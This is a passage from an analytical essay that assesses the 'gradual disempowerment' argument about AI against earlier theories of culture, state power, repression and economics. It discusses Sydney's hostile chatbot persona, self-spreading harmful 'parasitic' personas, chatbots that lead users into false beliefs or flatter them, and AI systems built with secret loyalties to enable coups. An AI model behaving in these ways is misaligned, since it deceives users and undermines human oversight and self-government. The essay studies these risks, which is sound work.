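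Suppose a sect tells its members to give away everything they own and stop taking medicine. Each member recruits an average of half a new member before dropping out or dying, so a hundred members recruit 50, who recruit 25, and the sect eventually disappears. Now suppose chatbots keep promoting the sect's teaching and bring in one more recruit for each member. A hundred members then lead to 150, and those to 225, so the sect grows even though it still ruins everyone who joins.

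Books already let an idea win converts after its author dies, but people still have to print, recommend and read them. Horkheimer, Adorno and Smythe also assumed a human audience. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems that write, choose and read cultural works, perhaps mostly for one another. An idea could then outlast the people it harmed. The paper applies Boyd and Richerson's reasoning about hosts to a case where their assumption that hosts are human fails, so by the three tests of repackaging it extends their theory.

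Removing a limit on harmful ideas doesn't by itself make ideas harmful, so the extension also depends on some pressure in a harmful direction. The paper suggests that machine culture might favour whatever AI systems find easy to understand and pass on, which could be bad for people but could also be irrelevant to them.

### Drift without AI

Robin Hanson, who had objected to Christiano's scenario in 2019, thinks the guardrail is already failing. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and many blog posts, he argues that cultures stay healthy only if there are many of them, bad ones fail often enough, and they don't change too fast in between. A few centuries ago the world had many peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war regularly destroyed some of them. Since then most have merged into something close to a single world culture, wealth and peace have protected it from failure, and its values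 have changed faster. Hanson therefore expects this culture to drift into customs that don't work, and considers falling birth rates the clearest symptom.

Hanson's account of cultural drift is the nearest precursor to the paper's claim about culture, because it concerns the same guardrail. It also challenges the paper's starting point, since Kulveit and colleagues assume that selection still keeps culture fairly well aligned. But the drift Hanson describes eventually corrects itself. If most people have too few children, groups that have many, such as the Amish, slowly replace them. That correction works only as long as culture depends on human populations. If machines could sustain a culture by themselves, it could outlast the people who began it.

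Hanson's evidence is open to question. Low birth rates are bad for a culture's survival, but many people choose small families and are happy with them. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether we judge outcomes by what people want or by their welfare, the same choice discussed above for the culture industry.

### Machine culture

Specialists in cultural evolution began to bring AI into their theory before 2025. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argued that intelligent machines affect all three parts of cultural evolution, which are variation (what new ideas appear), transmission (how people pass them on) and selection (which ones last). They also conjectured that machines learning from machine-made content could become a main driver of the process. The team included Joseph Henrich and Richard McElreath, who both trained with Boyd. Kulveit and colleagues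 cite this article for AI's growing role in culture, so that observation is not original to them.

Brinkmann and colleagues hope that competition among organisations that combine people and machines could be steered to protect human survival, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat competition among groups as a protection that AI may remove.

The best-documented example in *Machine culture* is the board game Go. By one measure, the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March of that year. AlphaGo enriched the human tradition of Go, because players copied its moves and also began to invent moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier players.

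People don't always preserve the solutions that machines discover. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which participants could imitate an AI's better but unintuitive solution, yet the people who learned after them did not adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, 2025) reports a later experiment in which such solutions did persist. For this to happen, people must be able to learn the solution and see that it works better, among other conditions.

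In all of these cases people decided what to keep. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes language today in a similar way, with machines supplying some of the variation while people and institutions still select. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that the theory developed around human thinking and social learning and needs to be re-examined now that machines take part. The disempowerment argument is about a later stage, in which machines also select.

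### Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues offer one real case that might belong to that stage. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, adopts Sydney's manner after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney may be an early example of a cultural pattern that lasts because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

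Ordinary publicity explains most of this. People found Sydney funny or frightening and shared it, journalists brought it to more readers, and a person had to write the prompt that brought it back. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published a theory that language models learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in their training data. If so, a model can imitate Sydney, as it can Sherlock Holmes, because its training data includes text about both.

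To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare Sydney with another chatbot character that had about as much press coverage and measure how much prompting each needs to reappear. They could also remove the coverage of Sydney from a model's training data and see whether the character still turned up. If Sydney came back more easily than equally famous characters, something about the models, beyond its fame, would seem to help it recur. So far, the case shows AI output passing through human culture into the training of new AI, with people making choices at nearly every step.

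In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described how users were carrying certain chatbot personas from one company's model to another's. She called them Spiral Personas and thought that most of them harmed their users. The great majority of her cases began with GPT-4o, but most large models could keep such a persona going.

Raymond Douglas, one of the disempowerment paper's two lead authors, then asked what the biology of parasites would predict about them. In *Persona Parasitology* he argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, so a persona may be sincerely friendly and still be part of a harmful pattern. How much harm the pattern can do depends on how it spreads.

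| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from a person | Harm it can afford to do |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low |
| Posts on forums and social media | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters training data | To upload it once | Highest of the routes that use people |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit set by human hosts |

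The last row is a small-scale version of the paper's claim about culture, and Douglas says it is unclear whether such patterns would become harmful to people. He also says the comparison with parasites might fail because text can be recombined more freely than genes, and because developers can change or withdraw the models that a pattern depends on. He expected distinct strains for different routes to appear within about a year, and wrote that personas still looking alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. This is a better test than any the disempowerment paper offers for Sydney.

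### Picking up words from a chatbot

Researchers have better evidence that chatbots influence people than that machines select culture. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in unscripted speech, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text. They later extended the study to podcasts from as recently as April 2026, analysing 737,083 hours of conversation. They compared the use of each word with that of a group of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, whose combined use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

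Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT came out, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than expected from the comparison. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

In another experiment by the team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

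A preference for the word "mug" is harmless, and people also pick up words from one another. But hundreds of millions of people use models from a few companies, so the models' influence is more like a broadcaster's than a neighbour's. These results therefore fit Horkheimer and Adorno's worry about standardisation better than the argument about hosts.

### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the disempowerment paper. They used Anthropic's models to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and rate the risk that a user would come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it take decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. These ratings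 concern individual judgement, which is much narrower than a loss of influence over society.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Including moderate cases, the rate was around 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations. That is probably an undercount, because people who were misled may not know it, and those who find out rarely go back and tell the chatbot.

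The finding most relevant to the attention economy is that, in a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. But when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message it had written, the ratings were well below average. People seem to like this kind of help until they see the consequences, much like the visitors to the quarrelsome website.

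A company that trained its AI on such ratings might teach it to please people at their own expense. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They had it choose from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers. Although the ratings create an incentive to please people in this way, the model's choices made bad answers neither much more nor much less common.

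The risks also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. The people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study shows that some people let Claude make judgements they might want to make themselves, but it can't show that this is changing the culture around them.

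### Do audiences resist?

The standard objection to Horkheimer and Adorno is that audiences think for themselves. Stuart Hall argued in 1973 that viewers may accept a programme's intended message, accept it in part or reject it. Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz tested this in the 1980s by showing the American soap opera *Dallas* to small groups in Israel and the United States. The groups understood it quite differently, and recent immigrants from the Soviet Union, for instance, were quick to suspect a hidden message.

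*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) makes a related complaint about Darwinian theories of cultural evolution, objecting that they treat people as passive imitators who pass on ready-made ideas, whereas people rework ideas by thinking about them. This is too harsh on Boyd and Richerson, whose models include the changes people make through their own learning. But it is a fair warning against calling people "hosts" and forgetting that they can change their minds.

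The history of "delve" supports the objection. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, and in the general sample it ended up 35 per cent below the level the comparison implied. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and speakers apparently began to avoid it. Newer versions of ChatGPT had also stopped using it so often, so deliberate avoidance may not explain the whole decline. Kulveit and colleagues fear that society will be slow to develop what they call "cultural antibodies", but in this case they developed in less than two years. However, "boast" and "meticulous" stayed popular, perhaps because nobody had made jokes about them. People can resist an influence more easily once they know it is there, and in the picture game only 3 per cent knew.

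Chatbots also make resistance harder in one respect, because a chatbot talks to each person privately and can adjust its answer when that person objects. The *Dallas* viewers all saw the same episode and could argue about it with friends. Sharma and colleagues found that users seldom pushed back in the flagged conversations, but this is weak evidence of passivity. The researchers flagged conversations partly because the user was deferring to the AI, so people who argued with it were less likely to be in the sample.

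The objection applies well to everything that still needs a human audience, including most of what AI produces today, but not to what AI systems write for other AI systems. A viewer who sees through a soap opera can switch it off, and if enough viewers do, the broadcaster loses its advertisers and has to make something else. When the audience is made up of machines, nobody loses anything if people refuse to watch.

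## The assumption that institutions must be staffed by people

Viewers have some power over a broadcaster because they can stop watching. Theories of taxation, war and revolt also assume that institutions depend on people, who can refuse to cooperate, though most of the theorists left this unstated. The strongest case for the disempowerment argument's originality is that Kulveit and colleagues state this assumption and ask what follows if AI makes it false.

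The case combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- Every large institution so far has needed people to run it.
- Those people can refuse, and the risk that they will refuse restrains rulers.
- Earlier theorists took this for granted and did not ask what would happen if it changed.
- AI could do these people's work without refusing.
- Institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them.

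Nobody seriously disputes that institutions have always needed people. The other claims are more doubtful.

### The tyrant's eyes and arms

Étienne de La Boétie was a French law student when he wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1550. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs his subjects to spy on and beat one another for him. La Boétie urged them to "resolve to serve no more," because a tyrant will fall if his subjects stop supporting him, even if they never attack him.

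Later in the essay, La Boétie explains why people go on serving. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear. Six hundred people profit under them, and the six hundred promote six thousand, who govern provinces and handle money. Eventually millions have some stake in the tyranny. So the tyrant doesn't need the goodwill of most of his subjects as long as he keeps this chain of people, each of whom gains from someone above them.

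David Hume (1741), in *Of the First Principles of Government*, narrowed the group further. He argued that because the governed always have more force than their governors, a government rests on opinion, meaning people's belief that it is useful or has a right to rule. But he allowed that a Roman emperor or a sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", as long as he led his guards "like men, by their opinion". If Hume was right, a despot who replaced his guards with machines would no longer depend on anyone's opinion.

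Hume also explained why fear alone can't support a government. One man's physical strength is limited, so he can frighten a country only through others who obey him for reasons other than fear. That explanation wouldn't hold for a man with an obedient army of machines either.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a strategy in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power comes from sources such as labour, skill, material resources and the ability to punish, all of which subjects supply and can withdraw. He listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, of which 103 are forms of noncooperation, including 23 kinds of strike. AI would weaken many of these methods by giving the ruler another source of labour and skill. It could less easily give him authority, which Sharp also counted as a source of power, but he might need it less.

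Michael Lipsky studied refusal on a smaller scale in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He described how teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many cases and too little time, so they decide for themselves when to apply a rule strictly, and their habits in effect become the policy. Kulveit and colleagues cite him to support their point that officials' judgement softens the letter of the law. But officials' freedom to refuse protects people only if the officials sympathise with them or at least fear them. In the American South, registrars for decades used their discretion to keep Black citizens from voting, and a machine that applied the same test to everyone might have been fairer.

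Specialists in public administration had already studied what happens when officials of this kind disappear. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had taken over nearly all individual decisions about student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Much of the clerks' discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems. This work is a counterexample to the claim that earlier writers always assumed institutions were staffed by people. It also suggests that automation may first reduce the number of people who can refuse, and bring it to zero only much later, if at all.

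### Arendt's robot soldiers

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt came closest to the disempowerment argument. In *On violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguished power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which depends on weapons and other tools. Writers since the start of the century had claimed that modern weapons made revolution hopeless. She replied that governments had always been far better armed than their citizens, but that this helped them only while soldiers obeyed orders. In the Hungarian revolution, the weapons changed hands within a few hours. She also mentions a National Guardsman who faced unarmed students in Berkeley, threw down his arms and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more.

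Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She wrote that only robot soldiers could end this dependence of violence on power. They would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man destroy anyone he liked by pressing a button. In *Reflections on Violence*, an article version from February 1969, she quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years", so she did not consider the possibility remote.

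So an earlier theorist did ask what would happen if armed forces had no human staff, and gave much the same answer 55 years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. The passage was not obscure, since the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes it in full.

Arendt gave the idea only a sentence or two, though, and considered only robots that kill. She insisted that violence can destroy power but never create it. That made good sense in 1969, because a man who could kill everyone in the country would still have needed somebody to grow his food. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a state whose machines also farm, keep the accounts and decide court cases. Arendt's definition of power is awkward for such a state, because she held that power belongs to a group of people acting together. The owner of those machines would have no power in her sense,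 yet he could get almost anything done.

### Do the guards refuse?

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. If the government badly mistreats the part of the population it recruits them from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers may also refuse particular orders.

There is good evidence that this matters. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against President Marcos, huge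 crowds protected the rebels, and the troops he sent against them would not fire on the crowds. He fled within four days. (The statistics probably overstate the effect of defections, since soldiers also change sides when they see that a government is about to fall.)

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that their success rate had fallen from 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent after 2010, although violent campaigns did far worse, at about 8 per cent. Governments had become better at repression, but Chenoweth put more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. They were smaller and relied less on strikes, which deprive a ruler of something he needs, and more on street demonstrations, which mostly show him how many people are angry. AI can explain little of this decline, but the decline shows that rulers can often survive mass protest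 even when their guards are human.

A single refusal rarely stops a ruler. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison for five years, and other commanders led the troops in. Refusals can stop a ruler only if so many people refuse that he can't replace them.

This has an implication that the disempowerment paper doesn't draw out. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers, and one in ten would obey any order. If a crackdown takes 50,000 soldiers, those 10,000 can't carry it out alone. If drones and surveillance reduce the number needed to 10,000, they can. The other soldiers can no longer prevent the crackdown by refusing once machines have replaced four fifths of the people it needs, well before the ruler has automated the whole army.

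The ruler would still have to know which soldiers were fanatics, and political scientists have studied how hard it is for rulers to rely on their own security services. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models a ruler who depends on security agents to stop opponents from organising. The agents can use their political influence to take some of what he gets from office, or enrich themselves through corruption, which takes nothing from him directly. In the model, both he and the agents do better if influence is their only option, and he is more likely to stay in power. Opportunities for corruption undermine him because they distort the agents' incentives to deal with threats. The agents' gains are agency rents, so he has a motive to replace them even if he never expects them to mutiny.

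But human agents may also know things that a ruler doesn't. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) gives several reasons why officials defy orders to repress. Some disagree with the regime or need to respond to the people in their district. Others know that a protest can't be controlled with the means they have. In that last case, the refusal is also a warning, which a ruler with perfectly obedient machines could lose unless the machines were better than his officials at predicting unrest.

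If automation did make repression reliable, it might change the kind of regime a ruler chooses. In the model from *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can fully repress political action create despotic regimes, while those with more moderate capacity may allow open opposition. AI could then end open political opposition in countries where rulers now tolerate some dissent because they can't suppress all of it. This prediction comes from a theory about human security forces, so a critic could fairly say that this part of the AI argument applies existing work.

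### Needed and enslaved

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the disempowerment paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Slavery shows how bad life can get even for people who are needed. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold and gave them no say in anything. On the Caribbean sugar islands in the eighteenth century, deaths generally outnumbered births, and planters bought more captives from Africa to maintain their workforce. They needed labour, but they didn't need any particular person to survive as long as replacements were cheap.

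People can even be enslaved because they are needed. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist together. If peasants can farm free land for themselves, nobody will work for a landowner unless the government forces them to. This seemed to explain why serfdom grew in Russia as the country expanded into sparsely populated land. Domar admitted that it didn't explain England, where plague made workers scarce in the fourteenth century but serfdom declined.

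Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) how labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. Suppose an overseer costs an estate 15 and can force its workers to produce ten extra sacks of grain. If a sack sells for 1, he isn't worth hiring. When plague kills many workers, grain becomes scarce and the price rises to 2. The extra sacks are now worth 20, so coercion is profitable. But the surviving workers may also be able to earn more in a nearby town. If the estate then has to spend 25 on overseers to keep them, coercion is no longer profitable. Whether the estate coerces its workers therefore depends on how easily they can leave as well as on how much it needs them.

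Egypt's mamluks, the guards in Hume's example, show that weapons and organisation matter too. They were also enslaved. Sultans bought them abroad as boys and trained them as soldiers, and in 1250 they took over the country. Their masters needed them, as planters needed field workers, but the mamluks were armed and could act together. On plantations, the masters were the organised group. Arendt notes that slaves always outnumbered their masters, and that the masters ruled through solidarity with one another rather than superior means of coercion.

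These cases seriously weaken any simple version of implicit alignment, because an institution can depend completely on people and still treat them atrociously. They also suggest that if automation ended a state's need for people's labour, the state would lose a reason to exploit them as well as a reason to listen to them, since nobody has a motive to enslave workers when machines are cheaper. The state might neglect them instead, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

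### Pensioners

Pensioners are the opposite case. Most no longer work, yet they are among the most influential voters in rich democracies. Since the early 2010s, for example, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Both main parties have been afraid to abandon this expensive promise.

The economists Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin argued in 1999 that not working can be a political advantage, because pressuring politicians takes time and retired people give up less than workers do to spend it. By this reasoning, a whole population without jobs might be a powerful lobby.

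Duvenaud expects such a lobby to provoke a crackdown. He told Wiblin that governments can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. He thinks a state that let people protest as freely as now would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of them had nothing else to do. Governments would also have less reason to let people move around freely, because they would no longer need people to get to work. Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing their political freedom because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. The prediction is consistent, but it assumes that the government would win the confrontation.

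Duvenaud also suspects that people who all lived on state payments would turn against one another. If the total is fixed, more for one group means less for the rest, so each group would have a reason to argue that others deserved less, or even to want them to have less freedom to make their case. He concedes that the groups could demand a larger total together. Pensioners already do this fairly well, though it helps that they want the same thing.

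In January 2005 pensioners in Russia blocked roads after the government replaced benefits such as free public transport with cash payments. The government responded by raising pensions. The pensioners had no labour to withhold, and Russian elections were becoming less free. But to clear the roads, the authorities would have had to order police officers, who also expected to grow old, to drag away people old enough to be their grandparents.

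Pensioners may therefore owe much of their influence to people who still do the state's work. Workers and officials have elderly parents, and most believe that pensioners have earned their pensions. If nobody worked, pensioners could no longer rely on such allies. Whether they would then lose their influence is unknown, because every society with pensioners has also had workers. The political success of a retired minority is therefore weak evidence that a whole population could retire safely.

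### What is left of the premise

The claim that institutions serve the people they need is false as it stands. A more defensible version is that people can make an institution take account of them if they can withhold something it needs and can't easily take by force or get from someone else, or if others who can do so take their side.

| Group | Does the ruler need them? | Can they withhold what he needs? | Can they count on allies who could refuse to serve him? |
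|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluks in Egypt | Yes | Yes | They hardly need any |
| Enslaved field workers | Yes | Only at terrible risk | Rarely |
| Pensioners in a democracy | Mostly for their votes | Yes, while officials respect elections | Yes |
| Everyone, if machines do all the work | No | They have nothing to withhold | No, unless the machines can refuse |

This version also covers the Gulf monarchies' easily replaced foreign workers. It supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kulveit and colleagues sometimes draw. The premise implies only that if a state no longer needed anybody, its citizens could no longer force it to pay pensions and hold elections. The state might still do so out of conviction or inertia. Whether it would stop depends on other pressures, such as competition between states, for which Kulveit and colleagues need separate arguments.

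### Coups with fewer accomplices

The same premise can support a prediction about a sudden seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, perhaps one person, do without such people, even in an established democracy. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the likeliest plotters, and describes three dangers:

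- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, so that no subordinate would be left to object.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then put to use, for example in an army.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A coup of this kind is deliberate misuse, so it falls outside the definition of structural risk. However, competitive pressure to automate an army could create the opportunity for one. Such a coup requires much less automation than gradual disempowerment, because the plotters would only have to replace the people whose refusal would stop them. They could do this while most citizens still had jobs.

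Those jobs could then be the citizens' best defence. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of rebel soldiers seized Berlin, and the army would not fight them. Workers called a general strike that cut off power and transport, senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up within days. Robot soldiers would not have helped him run the railways or the ministries. Once AI could also do the work of railwaymen and officials, a plotter would no longer have to fear such a strike. Gradual automation could therefore make a coup easier even if it had caused no political harm until then.

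Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. Institutions would then still depend on something that could refuse, though it would no longer be a person. A commander can't easily remove a soldier's reluctance to shoot his neighbours, because it comes from the soldier's own life. But whoever controls an AI system may be able to retrain it not to refuse, so the safeguard would depend on who has that control.

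Training AI to refuse illegal orders would also do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment than to prevent a coup. A coup usually involves a plainly illegal order, which the AI could refuse, but a tax office can replace another hundred clerks with software without anyone giving an illegal order.

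## Interacting systems and the claim that elites lose power too

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's defences against losing influence could fail together, because the economy, the state and culture affect one another. If only one institution changes, such as a tax office that replaces its clerks with software, the people who lose influence there might still defend themselves elsewhere, for instance by electing a government that taxes AI companies or by boycotting those companies' products. Kulveit and colleagues also think owners and rulers could lose power along with everyone else, whereas most older theories expect them to gain it. If both claims are new and correct, their paper adds a good deal to the theories it resembles.

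### The cost of a repair

Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen $20,000 a year. People can buy things again, so the economy goes back to producing what they want. But they now depend on the government for their whole income, so they have more to lose if it stops serving them. Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution as an example of how fixing one system can shift the burden to another.

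Two other arguments explain why it might stop. One is that the systems influence each other whether or not this serves human values. A company can lobby for a safety law or against it, and a government can use schools to teach people to question it or to obey it. The other is that similar incentives exist everywhere. A ministry has much the same reasons as a bank to replace slow and expensive staff, so the state may stop needing its citizens just when they need it most.

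The argument about incentives matters most, because shifting a burden from one system to another is dangerous only if the second system is likely to fail too. During the twentieth century, for example, people in rich countries shifted much of the cost of old age from families to the state, and most pensioners became more secure.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. Someone with 400,000 dollars invested at 5 per cent would then receive her 20,000 a year without the government having to renew the payment. Kulveit replied that property rights also depend on the state, and Davidson answered that they already do. Another commenter explained that someone who loses her savings won't starve if she can still work, but might if she has no other income. Davidson's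 scheme would make people less dependent on annual budgets, but they would still depend on the state's willingness to protect what they own.

### Myrdal, Polanyi, Lindblom and Mann

The economist Gunnar Myrdal described a self-reinforcing loop in *An American Dilemma* (1944). White Americans' prejudice kept Black Americans poor and badly educated, and their poverty then seemed to confirm the prejudice. Myrdal pointed out that the loop could also work in the other direction, since better schooling would weaken prejudice, which would make better schooling easier to get.

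Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, from the same year, is closer to the argument about shifted burdens. Polanyi wrote that nineteenth-century governments had tried to leave labour, land and money to the market, and that people had protected themselves with factory laws, unions, tariffs and central banks. These protections kept the markets from working as intended, which caused new trouble. In 1931 Britain's Labour government broke up over whether to cut unemployment benefit to defend the pound's value in gold. Polanyi thought that similar deadlocks elsewhere in Europe helped bring fascists to power.

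In Polanyi's account, people start to protect themselves whenever markets do enough damage, and they succeed partly because employers and governments need them. The disempowerment argument extends his theory to a case he did not consider, in which the damage continues but their efforts to protect themselves have lost their strength.

Charles Lindblom explained in *The Market as Prison* (1982) why a government may fail to correct an economy even when voters want it to. If it passes costly rules against pollution, companies may invest less and lay people off. Nobody has to intend this as a punishment. Voters blame the government for unemployment, so politicians learn to avoid such rules. Lindblom added that the market also confines people's thinking, because they come to regard it as fixed and consider only policies compatible with it. He therefore connected the economy, the state and culture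 more than four decades before the disempowerment paper.

Lindblom's mechanism relies on jobs, however, and a company that employs almost nobody can't frighten voters with layoffs. It could still threaten to pay its taxes elsewhere. If the repair made everyone's income depend on those taxes, that threat might restrain a government even more than unemployment does now.

The sociologist Michael Mann gave the most general account of interacting systems in the four volumes of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986–2013). He described societies as overlapping networks of ideological, economic, military and political power, none of which always dominates the rest. Economy, state and culture roughly cover all four if the army counts as part of the state, so Mann had already put the systems together. But he did not ask what would happen if the networks could run without people, and he thought societies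 were too messy for general laws. Kulveit and colleagues come close to proposing such a law when they argue that loss of human influence in one system tends to cause further loss in the others.

### Growth or decay

Such a tendency need not lead to catastrophe. Suppose we could measure how far each system has moved from serving people, and that something moves the economy by 100 units. In each period, every system keeps 90 per cent of its disturbance, because people repair the rest, and also passes some on to each of the other two. If it passes 10 per cent to each, then after one period the economy has 90 units and the state and culture have 10 each, so the total has grown from 100 to 110.

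| Share passed to each of the other systems | Total after 1 period | After 10 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 259 | 11,739 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 98 | 82 | 36 |

At 10 per cent, the total grows by 10 per cent each period, while at 4 per cent it shrinks by 2 per cent. The systems reinforce each other's problems in both cases, so we can't tell from reinforcement alone whether people eventually lose control.

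The model also suggests a better way to state the argument. Economies, states and cultures have always affected one another, and AI could make disturbances grow without strengthening those links. It would only have to make people worse at repairing damage, perhaps because people without jobs can't strike. Suppose the systems pass on 4 per cent, but repairs weaken slightly, so that each system keeps 93 per cent of its disturbance. The total now grows by 1 per cent a period.

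A long deterioration wouldn't prove that the process is out of control. If the economy passes 30 per cent of its disturbance to each of the other systems, which pass nothing on, the total rises for eight periods to about 273 and then fades. A disturbance can grow without limit only if it feeds back into the system where it began. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes such a loop, starting with culture, where people form the values with which they govern everything else. In its account, bad values lead to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and damages culture further. As evidence it cites social media algorithms that radicalise political debate, but the size of that effect is disputed, and it would establish only the link from culture to politics.

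*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a plausible reason why repairs would fail, which is that governments rush to help industries that visibly collapse and overlook slow losses. But it asserts without argument that people's economic role becomes "vestigial" within decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for bringing society into the theory of AI risk without analysing it in enough depth, which is a fair criticism of at least these two papers.

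Davidson asked why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another doing so. One of the disempowerment paper's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go the opposite way. Both possibilities are consistent with the paper's three arguments, and no one could tell which is more likely without numbers.

### Attempts to measure it

Nobody has measured these numbers. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators, such as the share of national income that goes to AI, but give no values for them. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators that help track several parts of society, but they don't show how much one part affects another.

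Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, come closest to an index. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist and propose some based on coalitions, meaning groups that can settle a decision. On a committee of nine that votes by majority, any five members can do so, which makes 126 possible coalitions of five. If AI systems take four of the seats, the five remaining people can still outvote them, but only if all five agree, so just one of the 126 coalitions is entirely human. If AI systems take a fifth seat, people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote.

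Moon and Boudreaux say people can also lose influence when an organisation gives fewer of them a part in its decisions, or when AI chooses which options reach them. In the end, the same small coalition decides everything. That coalition could be an AI system or a human dictator and his brother, so anyone using the measure has to check who belongs to the coalition as well as its size.

Measuring AI use is easier, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics can't distinguish helpful uses from harmful ones. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of that code or may just be getting more done. One proposed test is to send a human overseer some decisions she should reject and see whether she approves them.

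Even a good measure of people's influence at one moment would not show whether a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 as shorthand for human agency, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to recover. Researchers would therefore need to test whether people could recover, perhaps by checking whether an organisation could run for a week with its AI switched off.

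### Davidson's objection

Even if the systems did reinforce one another's failures, the people at the top might not be harmed. Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way without anyone plotting it, and he considers this a new route to concentrated power. But he thinks the paper gives little reason to expect the owners of AI companies and the leaders of powerful states to lose influence too, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what they want.

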